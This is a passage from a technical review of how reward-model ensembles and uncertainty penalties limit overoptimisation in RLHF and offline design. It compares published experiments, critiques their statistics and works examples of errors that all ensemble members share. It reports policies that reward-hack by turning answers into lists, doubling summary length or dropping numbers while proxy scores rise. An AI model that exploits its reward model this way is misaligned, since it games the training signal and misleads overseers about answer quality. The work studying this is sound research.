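Limiting search by disagreement is worth training extra models for only if the search ends with a higher true score. A higher score is weak evidence that σ works, because averaging several proxies cancels part of their separate errors even when σ is useless. In the earlier example with s = e = 1 and n = 100, the winner's true value is 1.77 units above average when one proxy ranks the candidates. The mean of five proxies with independent errors has an error variance of 0.2 instead of 1, which raises the winner's true value to 2.29 units, a gain of 29%. If all five share half of the error variance, the gain is 12%. A good experiment therefore compares the disagreement penalty with the plain ensemble mean as well as with a single proxy.

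### Offline design

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) is a set of design tasks, each with a fixed dataset and no further measurements allowed. Its baselines include gradient ascent on a single network's prediction, on the mean of an ensemble's predictions, and on the ensemble's lowest prediction.

Both ensembles beat the single network at choosing the body shape of a simulated four-legged robot called Ant and the weights of a controller for Hopper, although the Hopper results varied a lot between runs. In a search for materials that superconduct at high temperatures, the single network did slightly better than either ensemble. On TF-Bind-8, all three came close to the best possible score. Neither the mean nor the minimum was consistently better, so these results give little reason to think that pessimism added much to averaging.

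Conservative objective models (COMs) build the pessimism into training instead. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues proposed them in 2021. They train one network to minimise

average (f̂(x) − y)² + α[average f̂(x′) − average f̂(x)],

where x runs over the measured designs and x′ over designs that gradient ascent reaches from them. The second term lowers the scores of the designs that a search would find and raises those of the measured ones. If the network starts to give a very high score to a sequence with twelve binding sites, gradient ascent moves towards that sequence and training pushes its score down. The method needs no estimate of σ, but it can also push down unfamiliar designs that are truly good.

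COMs did far better than all three versions of gradient ascent on Ant and also beat them on Hopper, but did worse on superconductors and TF-Bind-8. Compute was not matched, since COMs train a single network but run a search inside the training loop. The main measure in *Design-Bench* is the best true score among 128 proposals, which is a poor guide for a designer who must commit to one.

### Five reward models against one

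Coste and colleagues ran the founding study for language models, repeating Gao and colleagues' gold-model design with openly available models. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model of human preferences from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model scored them. They then trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the resulting preferences. In one version of the data, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

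The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data. They differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. The search maximised the mean of the members' scores, the lowest of those scores, or the mean minus λ times their variance.

In best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies and n up to 12,500, all three ensemble scores (the mean, the lowest score and the variance-penalised score) improved the final gold score. The gain over the average single model was up to about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. With noise, selecting by the mean still led to overoptimisation, but selecting by either of the other two scores did not. Without noise, overoptimisation was hard to observe at the values of n that were feasible to run, so the evidence that these two pessimistic scores prevent it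 in best-of-n comes mainly from the noisy data.

The single models behaved very differently from one another. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. A developer who chose one model by its validation loss could therefore have picked a bad one, which is a practical reason to use several.

Percentage gains in a reward model's score are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain, but if every score were 10 units higher, the same improvement would be under 3%. Win rates avoid this problem. With 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the judge preferred the answers chosen with the variance penalty to those chosen by a single model 58.2% of the time. This is a modest advantage, which the 75% figure can make sound much larger.

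PPO was a harder test, and without a KL penalty both pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation over 3,000 training steps but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which kept the gold score significantly lower. If training has made an answer e¹⁰⁰ times more probable, a weight of 0.01 subtracts 1 from its reward and a weight of 0.2 subtracts 20, so the smaller weight lets the policy move much further from where it started.

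In a longer run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels and the 0.01 penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best level. This is encouraging for a developer who does not know when to stop. However, Coste and colleagues chose both the KL weight and λ using gold scores, which a developer without access to the true objective would not have.

Disagreement grew during PPO when the policy was trained on the ensemble's mean score. With noisy labels, the variance between members rose about 2.5 times under this training, but only about 20% when a variance penalty with λ = 0.1 was added. The penalty evidently kept the policy away from answers the members disagreed on. The small rise in variance doesn't show that the proxy's error also stayed low, because the policy was trained to keep the variance down.

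Sample answers show that a higher gold score didn't ensure a correct answer. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model gave a long answer that kept repeating the word "hub". The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a shorter, more fluent answer, but it placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Such a small language model would make factual errors under any reward, so the example isn't evidence against ensembles.

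### What the penalty adds to the mean

The win rates also roughly separate the effect of averaging from that of pessimism. The table gives each method's win rate against single reward models, as a percentage, according to the judge and with 25% label noise.

| Search | Size of each reward model | Ensemble mean | Mean with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 |
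| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In best-of-n, most of the advantage came from averaging. The mean alone was 8 to 22 points above an even split, and the penalty added only 0.4 to 3.6 points. In PPO, the penalty added 7 or 8 points, and with the smallest reward models it accounted for almost the whole advantage. A likely reason is that PPO can move much further from the original model than best-of-n, and so reaches more answers on which the ensemble members disagree. The PPO figures are less certain, with standard deviations of about 3.5 points across the five single models.

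The best-of-n experiments compare methods at equal search strength because every method chose from the same number of answers. PPO runs of equal length, however, can end at different KL values. These values are approximate, since Coste and colleagues estimated KL as half the average squared log-ratio between new and original probabilities. This estimate is accurate only when the ratios are close to 1. For whole answers that had all become e²⁰ times more probable, it would give 200 nats instead of 20.

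Compute was not matched in either search, since each win rate compares five reward models with single models of the same size. The win rates therefore do not show whether a developer with a fixed budget would do better with an ensemble or one larger model. Ensembles still helped at 1.3 billion parameters, so using larger models did not remove the benefit of using several.

### Cheaper ensembles and rival methods

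Ahmed and colleagues put three heads on a shared encoder, which used nearly the same compute as a single reward model and did about as well as three separate ones. To compare the heads with a single model, they ran PPO for 15 epochs on the lowest of the three heads' scores and used a 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same family to compute the gold score. Under ordinary PPO the gold score rose and then fell, and using the three heads largely prevented the fall.

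This is good evidence that a pessimistic score can help without much extra computation, at least in this set-up. But no run used the mean of the heads, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement from three members to four and little after that, but Ahmed and colleagues stopped at three because they understood earlier work to have found no gain from four or five.

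Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, dispense with the ensemble. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers e, its last-layer embedding, and multiplies it by a vector of weights to get the score. They estimate the uncertainty of that score as

U = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ,

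where I is the identity matrix, b and λ are constants, and the sum runs over the answers in the training data. U is small for answers whose embeddings resemble those in the data. In the simplest case, where each answer has one feature of its own and λ = 1, a feature that appears N times has U = b/√(N + 1), the same form as Jin and colleagues' penalty. The matrix M takes one calculation after training.

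The formula can understate uncertainty because it counts individual answers, while the reward model learns only from differences between them. If both answers in every training pair are equally polite, the comparisons contain no information about how much politeness matters, yet politeness still counts as a familiar feature in M. Like disagreement among heads on a shared encoder, U depends only on the embedding, so it can't reflect differences between answers that the embedding omits.

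Zhang and colleagues tested U by running PPO with a 7-billion-parameter proxy and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, measuring both scores every ten steps. U rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores grew, on both a conversation dataset and a summary dataset. Disagreement between three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, especially for summaries, and using five such models did not solve the problem. Unlike most tests of disagreement, this one used answers that a search had produced. But the gap widens during training, so anything else that rises with training would also correlate with it. The test is therefore better evidence that U can warn of overoptimisation than that it can identify the overrated answers at a given step.

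The search method, AdvPO, also applies the uncertainty differently. It finds the one set of plausible weights that gives the policy's answers the lowest average reward, then trains the policy to increase that reward. Suppose an unfamiliar feature has a value of +1 in half of the policy's answers and −1 in the other half. An error in its weight raises the reward for one half by as much as it lowers the reward for the other, so the average stays correct. A penalty on each answer would lower the reward for both halves, but AdvPO applies no penalty for this feature. It also compares the policy's answers with reference answers, such as ones people have marked as good.

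The final comparison used reward models trained on human preferences instead of a judge's labels. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order. When its two judgments conflicted or it called a tie, three people voted. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the first method named, and most of the rest are ties.

| Comparison | Conversations, wins–losses (200 prompts) | Summaries, wins–losses (100 prompts) |
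|---|---|---|
| Penalty on U against ordinary PPO | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
| Penalty on U against ensemble penalty | 39.5–31.0 | 64–26 |
| AdvPO against ordinary PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO against ensemble penalty | 43.0–30.5 | 77–20 |

Much of AdvPO's large advantage in summaries came from the reference answers, because its margin fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO had them too. Either of AdvPO's two margins over PPO with reference answers could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain both together. In conversations, the simple penalty on U beat ordinary PPO by 67 answers to 54, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

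The table doesn't directly compare the ensemble penalty with ordinary PPO. But both other methods beat the ensemble by at least as much as they beat PPO, which suggests that the ensemble penalty did little or no better than no penalty. The three models in the ensemble had about 9 billion parameters in total, compared with 7 billion for the single model. Each was therefore smaller and probably worse at judging answers, so the result doesn't show that disagreement between larger models would fail.

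The choice of final checkpoint may also have helped AdvPO. Zhang and colleagues picked the PPO checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. The proxy itself assigns that reward, so this method favours overoptimised checkpoints. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that PPO still overoptimised against ensembles of four reward models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, with proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter judge. Neither penalising the members' variance nor taking their lowest score stopped the gold score from falling. Coste and colleagues also found that ensembles alone are not enough to prevent overoptimisation in PPO. Dai and colleagues suspect that the members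 overrated the same unfamiliar answers, a problem Eisenstein and colleagues had reported earlier.

Their alternative, BSPO, adds a second output to the reward model that estimates which tokens could occur at each point in its training answers. Tokens without this support get the lowest possible value during reinforcement learning. The proxy agreed with the judge on 75.9% of comparisons involving fully supported answers and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop in agreement, because unsupported answers become more common late in training, when optimization has also had more time to push the policy toward overrated answers. BSPO kept the gold score rising in all three experiments and used one reward model instead of four.

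| Comparison | Compute | KL | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, best-of-n | Five reward models against one | Matched by n | 7-billion-parameter model |
| Coste and colleagues, PPO | Five against one | Curves show KL; win rates not matched | Same model |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Three heads against one, nearly equal | Curves show KL | 6.7-billion-parameter model |
| Zhang and colleagues, penalty on U against ensemble | 7 billion parameters against about 9 billion | Same penalty weight, not the same KL | GPT-4 and people |
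| Dai and colleagues, BSPO against ensembles | One reward model against four | Not matched | 8-billion-parameter model |

### Discounting rewards and the "paradox" of pessimism

Two papers from 2026 make broader claims about uncertainty and pessimism, but both have problems that limit what a designer can take from them. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the score by a measure of uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty:

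J = μ / [1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)].

Here σ_m is the disagreement between five estimates of future reward, σ_h is the disagreement between human annotators, and λ, α and β set their weights. With λ = 2 and α = 0.5, one unit of σ_m halves the score. Halving a negative score raises it, for example from −4 to −2, so a search would prefer the uncertain option. The formula therefore only works properly for positive scores, and reward models often give negative ones.

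The main test is a small grid in which an agent should reach a goal worth 10 points but can also collect 4 points from a trap that harms the true objective. The ordinary agent hit the trap 16.2 times on average. Discounting the reward by model disagreement alone reduced this to 4 hits, discounting by annotator disagreement alone reduced it to 9, and using both reduced it to about zero. An agent that computed both signals but did not use them to discount the reward still hit the trap 13.5 times.

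The annotators were simulated. One gave stable estimates close to the trap's true cost, another rated the trap moderately appealing, and a third gave it highly variable rewards, so the annotators disagreed about the trap by design. The effect of model disagreement is harder to explain, because an agent that visits the trap often should learn its observed reward well, and the five estimates should converge.

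Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Singha defines the alignment gap as the difference between observed and true returns, which are 9.1 and −4.0 for the full method. The gap is therefore 13.1, not the reported 3.2, and the improvement over the ordinary agent is 83%, not 96%. The full method's true return was negative, so it avoided the trap without doing the task well. In its simulated robot experiments, the paper treats returns of about 350 on Walker2d as signs of exploitation. Yu and colleagues' policies earned 1,400 to 1,900 on the same robot, so 350 is not clearly suspicious. None of the experiments used a language model.

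Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that conservative training can make a model more prone to overoptimisation later. They first trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's β setting controls how close the trained model stays to the original, and is unrelated to the β in a lower confidence bound. They then trained each version further against the mean score of three reward models. They measured the true objective as the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that can be marked without a learned judge.

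The damage measure adds up how far the proxy's relative improvement exceeds the true score's. It rose from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38. Disagreement between the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09. If the result held up, starting from a cautious model would not protect against a later search on a learned reward.

The evidence for this trend is weak, because there was only one run at each of three settings of β, and three numbers come out in increasing order by chance one time in six. The weight on the KL penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the stages were not independent. The proposed cause was that conservative training makes the model's answers less varied, and that these answers fall outside the reward models' training data. But the measured variety was almost the same at all three settings, and answers at higher β were closer to the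 training data.

The damage measure may be distorted because it divides each score by its starting value plus a constant of about 10⁻⁷. If no answer in the first batch was correct, a later accuracy of 36% would become a relative score of about three million. The low-β run showed negative swings of about that size, which do not count towards the measure. The proxy's relative score has a similar problem because it depends on the reward models' arbitrary zero point. The search also maximised the mean without penalising disagreement, so the experiment does not test the methods described here.

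### When the judge is another learned model

Most of the "true" scores in these experiments came from another trained network. In the gold-model experiments this is partly a strength, because the gold model supplied the training labels. Its scores are therefore correct by definition within the experiment, and the researchers could query it millions of times. It is uncertain whether the results would carry over to human judgments. Human preferences may be harder to learn than the output of a network that resembles the proxy, and real annotators do not mislabel a random 25% of examples. They may systematically favour long or confident answers, which would mislead every member of an ensemble in the same way.

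A judge that shares errors with the proxy also overstates the benefit of a search. In the earlier example with s = e = 1 and n = 100, the winner's true value is 1.77 units above average. If the judge shares half of the proxy's error variance and makes no other errors, it would score the winner 2.66 units above average. Shared errors are plausible when the judge and proxy come from the same family of pretrained models, as they did for Ahmed and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues.

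In sequence design, the judge is usually a model fitted to real measurements, and the search gives it sequences far from any measured in a laboratory. *Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve sequence-design methods and found that their ranking changed with the judge's architecture, and also when only its random seed changed. The paper identifies poor predictions on out-of-distribution sequences as a key cause and proposes adding biophysical checks on whether a sequence is viable.

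If the judge overrates unfamiliar sequences in the same way as the proxy, a benchmark like this can make a reckless search look better than a cautious one even when its designs are worse. In *Design-Bench*, COMs did worse than plain gradient ascent on the superconductor task, which also uses a learned judge, but better on the Ant and Hopper tasks, which use physical simulators. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but the simulator results deserve more weight.

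An easy precaution is to train several judges with different seeds and report how often they agree on which search method is better. This would reveal cases where the ranking of methods depends on chance in the judge's training, but not errors that all the judges make.

### Tests with people and laboratories

Among the language-model studies described here, only Zhang and colleagues used human judgement to compare methods, and only where GPT-4 was inconsistent or undecided. Dai and colleagues ran an additional test in which a language model imitated human evaluators, and they call for validation in real settings.

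The human-assisted comparisons were also small. If people preferred the answers from a disagreement-penalised search 58% of the time, as the judge did in Coste and colleagues' study, an experiment would need about 300 comparisons without ties to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Zhang and colleagues had 200 prompts for conversations and 100 for summaries, and many of the conversation comparisons were ties, so they could easily have missed an advantage of that size.

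For biological sequences, TF-Bind-8 comes closest to a laboratory test, because every possible sequence has a measured score. But ordinary gradient ascent already does nearly as well as possible on it, which leaves little room to show whether using disagreement helps. Searches can go badly wrong on long proteins and DNA sequences, but the comparisons covered here evaluated those designs with stored measurements, simulators or learned models. No one synthesized the proposed sequences to test which scoring rule had chosen better ones.

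## Errors that all ensemble members share

Disagreement can reveal an error only if some ensemble members make it and others do not. When five networks all overrate a sequence by the same amount, σ is small, and so is any penalty based on it. Such errors are likely because the members usually differ in little besides their random seeds.

Some shared errors come from the data. If a laboratory measured a sequence once and the reading was one unit too high, every network trained on it learns the same error. Biases shared by annotators affect reward models in the same way. Other shared errors come from the models. Networks with the same architecture tend to extend a trend beyond the data in similar ways, for example from two binding sites to twelve. Reward models that start from the same pretrained language model also share its internal representation of each answer and any associations it learned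 from its training text.

### Shared and individual error

Let c(x) be the part of the error at x that all members share, and u_m(x) the part specific to member m. The mean prediction is off by c plus the average of the u_m. Computing σ means subtracting the mean from each prediction, which removes c completely. If the parts are independent of each other and average zero,

error variance of the mean = Var(c) + Var(u)/M

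expected σ² = Var(u),

where σ² has the divisor M − 1. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive the same split for panels of language-model judges, with a divisor of M.

Suppose each of five members has an error variance of 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Then the shared part of the error, c, has a variance of 0.8, and each member's individual part, u, has a variance of 0.2. The mean's error has a standard deviation of √0.84, or about 0.92, while the expected disagreement is only √0.2, or about 0.45.

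| Correlation between members | Standard deviation of the mean's error | Typical σ | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 1.04 |

As the correlation between members' errors rises, the mean's error grows and the members agree more. Training more members barely helps. At a correlation of 0.8, training fifty members reduces the mean's error only from 0.92 to 0.90 and leaves σ at about 0.45.

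The winner's curse makes this worse. A designer who ignored the shared part of the error would estimate the mean's error as σ/√5, or 0.2, and would expect the highest-scoring of 100 equally good candidates to score about 0.5 units too high. The actual overestimate is about 2.3 units.

Rescaling σ on held-out data, here by a factor of about 2, can correct its average size, but the right factor depends on the correlation between members' errors. If that correlation is 0.8 near the training data and 0.99 far from it, the factor should be about 10 on the distant inputs, so the rescaled σ is five times too small there.

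Even if σ is the right size on average, it may be useless for choosing between candidates. If the errors are normal and their variances are the same for every candidate, σ is statistically independent of the mean's error, however correlated the members are. Disagreement helps only if candidates with large individual errors also tend to have large errors in the mean. This is plausible but not guaranteed on many unfamiliar inputs, where the data constrain neither kind of error well.

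### An input that every rule gets wrong

The earlier example of A, B and C can be extended with a fourth input, D. The five networks score it 3.2, 3.3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.2, but its true value is 0.5.

| Rule | Score of D | Best score among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble mean | 3.20 | 3.00 (B) |
| μ − σ | 3.14 | 2.36 (C) |
| μ − 0.5σ² | 3.198 | 2.498 (B) |
| μ − σ² | 3.196 | 2.480 (C) |
| Lowest member | 3.1 | 2.3 (C) |

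Every rule picks D. Increasing β doesn't help, because D has the highest mean and no other input has a smaller σ. The guarantee for the lower confidence bound applies when the proxy's error is at most βσ, which for D requires a β of about 43. At that β, D's lower bound is 0.5, which is about right, but D still ranks first because the other three bounds are negative. Taking the lowest score from any network fails because even that score is 2.6 units too high for D.

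A laboratory that seeks disagreement would also miss the problem. With β = 1, the upper confidence bound is 4.00 for B and 3.26 for D, so the laboratory would test B first.

No formula can detect a shared error from the scores alone. The five predictions for D would be the same if its true value were 3.2. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any function h(x) to the true objective and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error therefore requires either outside evidence or an assumption about where such errors occur.

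### How a penalised search reaches shared errors

An ensemble of five networks might score two bad sequences, each with a true value of zero. One network scores the first at 10 and the other four score it at 0, while all five score the second at 2. Both sequences have a mean score of 2, so a search that maximises the mean ranks them equally. The first has σ = 4 and the second has σ = 0, so a search with any penalty on disagreement ranks the second higher.

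The same thing happens gradually during a long search. The penalised score is the true value, plus the shared error, plus the average individual error, minus the penalty. The penalty grows when a change raises only one network's prediction, but not when it raises all five equally, whether the increase is real or an error. Once the search has found most of the real improvements within reach, the easiest remaining gains in the score may come from shared errors. Evolution, gradient ascent and reinforcement learning can all exploit these errors without changing σ.

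Low disagreement at the end of a penalised search is weak evidence of success, because the policy may have either avoided errors or moved to errors that the models share. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the variance between reward models stayed low under the penalty, but only the gold scores suggested that the policy had mostly avoided errors.

### Different pretraining against different fine-tuning

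Gleave and Irving had suspected that reward models agree too much because they share a pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

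The study used two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a "pretrain" ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while members of a "finetune" ensemble shared one pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factually consistent news summaries. The first two used human preferences, and the third used labelled examples of whether one text follows from another.

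The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, accuracy was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more after a search. When one model chose the best of 64 summaries, its own score rose by 2.21 units over a single draw. The rise was 1.96 units when measured with models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 when measured with models from other runs. A designer who checked the result with another model from the same run would have missed about half of the exaggeration that models from other runs revealed.

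The next table shows the percentage of cases in which a larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than one from the unoptimised language model. Each selected answer came from a set of 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean minus σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
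| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 84.7 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 79.7 |

Varying the pretraining seed worked better than varying only the fine-tuning seed in all six rows, by 1 to 4 points. Penalising disagreement by subtracting σ helped in only one row, the one for the smallest models on summaries. These results support averaging over more varied models, but give little support to penalising their disagreement.

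Reinforcement learning still overoptimised against the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 on Reddit summaries. For the smallest reward models, the larger model's average score fell from −0.46 to −1.78 with single models, from −0.46 to −1.31 with finetune ensembles and from −0.34 to −0.82 with pretrain ensembles. For 3-billion-parameter reward models at the weaker penalty, the average was about 2.36 with both kinds of ensemble and 1.73 with single models.

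The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a general-purpose language model, PaLM 2, as a judge. Its judgements also favoured ensembles over single models, but they showed more overoptimisation than the larger reward model's scores did, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from the original model.

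### Reward hacking that survived the ensembles

They then looked for ways in which the trained policies had drifted far from both the original model and the preference data. They found five, and the pretrain ensemble followed its individual members in all of them:

- About half of the assistant's answers became lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passages that the Reddit summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
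- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries left out most numerical details.

The plots show these trends only for pretrain ensembles, but members of finetune ensembles have even more in common, so there is little reason to expect finetune ensembles to do better.

The reward models' biases toward longer summaries and toward lists seem to have different origins. In the preference data, preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so the models learned a small tendency from the data and exaggerated it. But lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant answers, so the labels show no obvious preference for them. The models may favor lists because of pretraining, or because lists tend to share some other feature of good answers.

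These trends show that the policies exploited associations common to all the reward models. The fall in the judges' scores is the evidence that this harmed the answers. The trends do not measure how much harm each association did, and some users may like lists.

### Later tests

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure in a language model trained on GSM8K mathematics problems with rewards from several evaluator models. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one. Accuracy improved at first, but with extended training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The language model had apparently found answers that all the evaluators scored highly.

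Afrin and Shihab ran a milder search on the same kind of problem. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each question, and panels of one to five judges chose among them. Using the mean score, the full panel chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test questions, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. Averaged over all possible panels, moving from one judge to five gained 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), a small part of the possible improvement. Penalising disagreement and ranking answers by their lowest score each reached 10.8%, too close to the mean's 10.0% to distinguish.

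Models from different companies also make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

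When all nine judges agreed, the panel's verdict was right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 63% when they didn't. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous, so a user who assumed independence would have expected one error in 10,000 unanimous verdicts instead of one in 11. Kohli selected items to cover a wide range of disagreement among people, so some of these errors concern questions with no clear answer. But grouping the items by how much people disagreed explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

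*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. After controlling for accuracy, coming from the same company raised the figure by only 2 percentage points. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even across companies, so using judges from several providers may add less diversity than it seems to, especially if all the judges are accurate.

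*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 problems, among more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. A faulty answer key could explain a few such cases, but whether the models or the labels are at fault makes no difference in a search, because the ensemble gives no warning either way.

### When averaging approaches the ideal

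A theorem from May 2026 seems at first to contradict these results. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a language model trained on the average of enough reward models approaches the true reward it would reach by training on the true objective. The gap shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of reward models, so four times as many models should halve it.

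The theorem concerns the best possible policy under the KL penalty described earlier, with weight η. The proof has two steps:

1. If the true rewards and the proxy's scores are bounded, the loss from using the proxy is at most a constant times its root-mean-square error over the original model's answers. The constant depends on η and on how much the true reward varies.
2. If the n reward models are independent draws whose average over all possible training runs equals the true reward for every answer, the root-mean-square error of their mean falls as 1/√n.

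The second step fails when members share errors. If the average prediction over training runs is r* + b, where r* is the true reward and b is a bias, the mean of n models approaches r* + b as n grows. The mean squared error of this ensemble has two parts, the average of b² and a term that shrinks as 1/n, and adding models reduces only the second.

The assumption that independent runs average to the true reward is hard to satisfy. Runs trained on the same preference data all inherit its noise, so averaging over even infinitely many random seeds would not recover the true reward. Training each run on fresh data would fix this, but it would not remove a bias that all annotators share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave systematic bias to future work.

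A small example shows how much depends on it. Suppose the original language model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt:

| Kind of answer | Original probability | True reward | Average score over all training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary | 89% | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed but appealing | 1% | 0 | 6 |

The original model's average true reward is 1.19. An ensemble of infinitely many reward models gives exactly the scores in the last column.

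| KL weight η | True reward after training on the true objective | True reward after training on the infinite ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.08 |

At η = 1, flawed answers make up 48% of the trained model's output, and the model is worse than before training. The uncertainty in the infinite ensemble's mean is zero throughout. A strong KL penalty limits the damage at η = 2 but also gives up some of the possible gain. If the flawed answers instead averaged a score of 0 over training runs, the two columns would match at every η, as the theorem implies.

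So the theorem justifies averaging as a way to reduce individual errors, which agrees with the experiments. But it doesn't show how much error the members share, which determines whether training the sixth or the hundredth model is worthwhile.

### What the proposed remedies can detect

Each remedy for shared errors addresses only some of their causes. The table lists four: using members with different pretraining, training members on different data sources, training members to make different predictions away from the data, and adding a penalty based on distance from the training examples.

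| Cause of the shared error | Different pretraining | Different data sources | Members pushed apart | Distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in one source of labels | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bias in every source of labels | No | No | No | No |
| Association from one pretraining run | Yes | No | Only away from the data | Only away from the data |
| A trend that all members extend too far | Sometimes | If one source covers those inputs | Yes | Yes |

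**Different pretraining.** Using different base models varies an ensemble's pretraining more than changing a base model's random seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings.

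Five reward models built on Gemma would share Gemma's preference, so σ would not reveal it. If the ensemble mixed the two families, its members would disagree. That disagreement would show that the score depends on the choice of base model, but not which family is right, and here neither is necessarily wrong. Mixing families also would not remove any bias that both acquired from similar training text.

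**Different data sources.** Suppose a laboratory takes sixteen readings of a sequence, each with noise of standard deviation 1. If four models all fit the average of the sixteen, their disagreement σ is zero, though the average has a typical error of 0.25. If each model instead fits its own four readings, σ is typically about 0.5. The mean of the four models is as accurate as before, and σ/√4 now correctly estimates its error. But if the instrument reads one unit too high every time, σ is still 0.5 while the mean is one unit off, and only a second instrument with a different fault could reveal the error.

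Splitting the data among members makes real networks less accurate, which this example leaves out. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data for that reason. Collecting labels from a second laboratory or group of annotators avoids this loss but costs money, and it helps only if the second source's errors differ from the first's.

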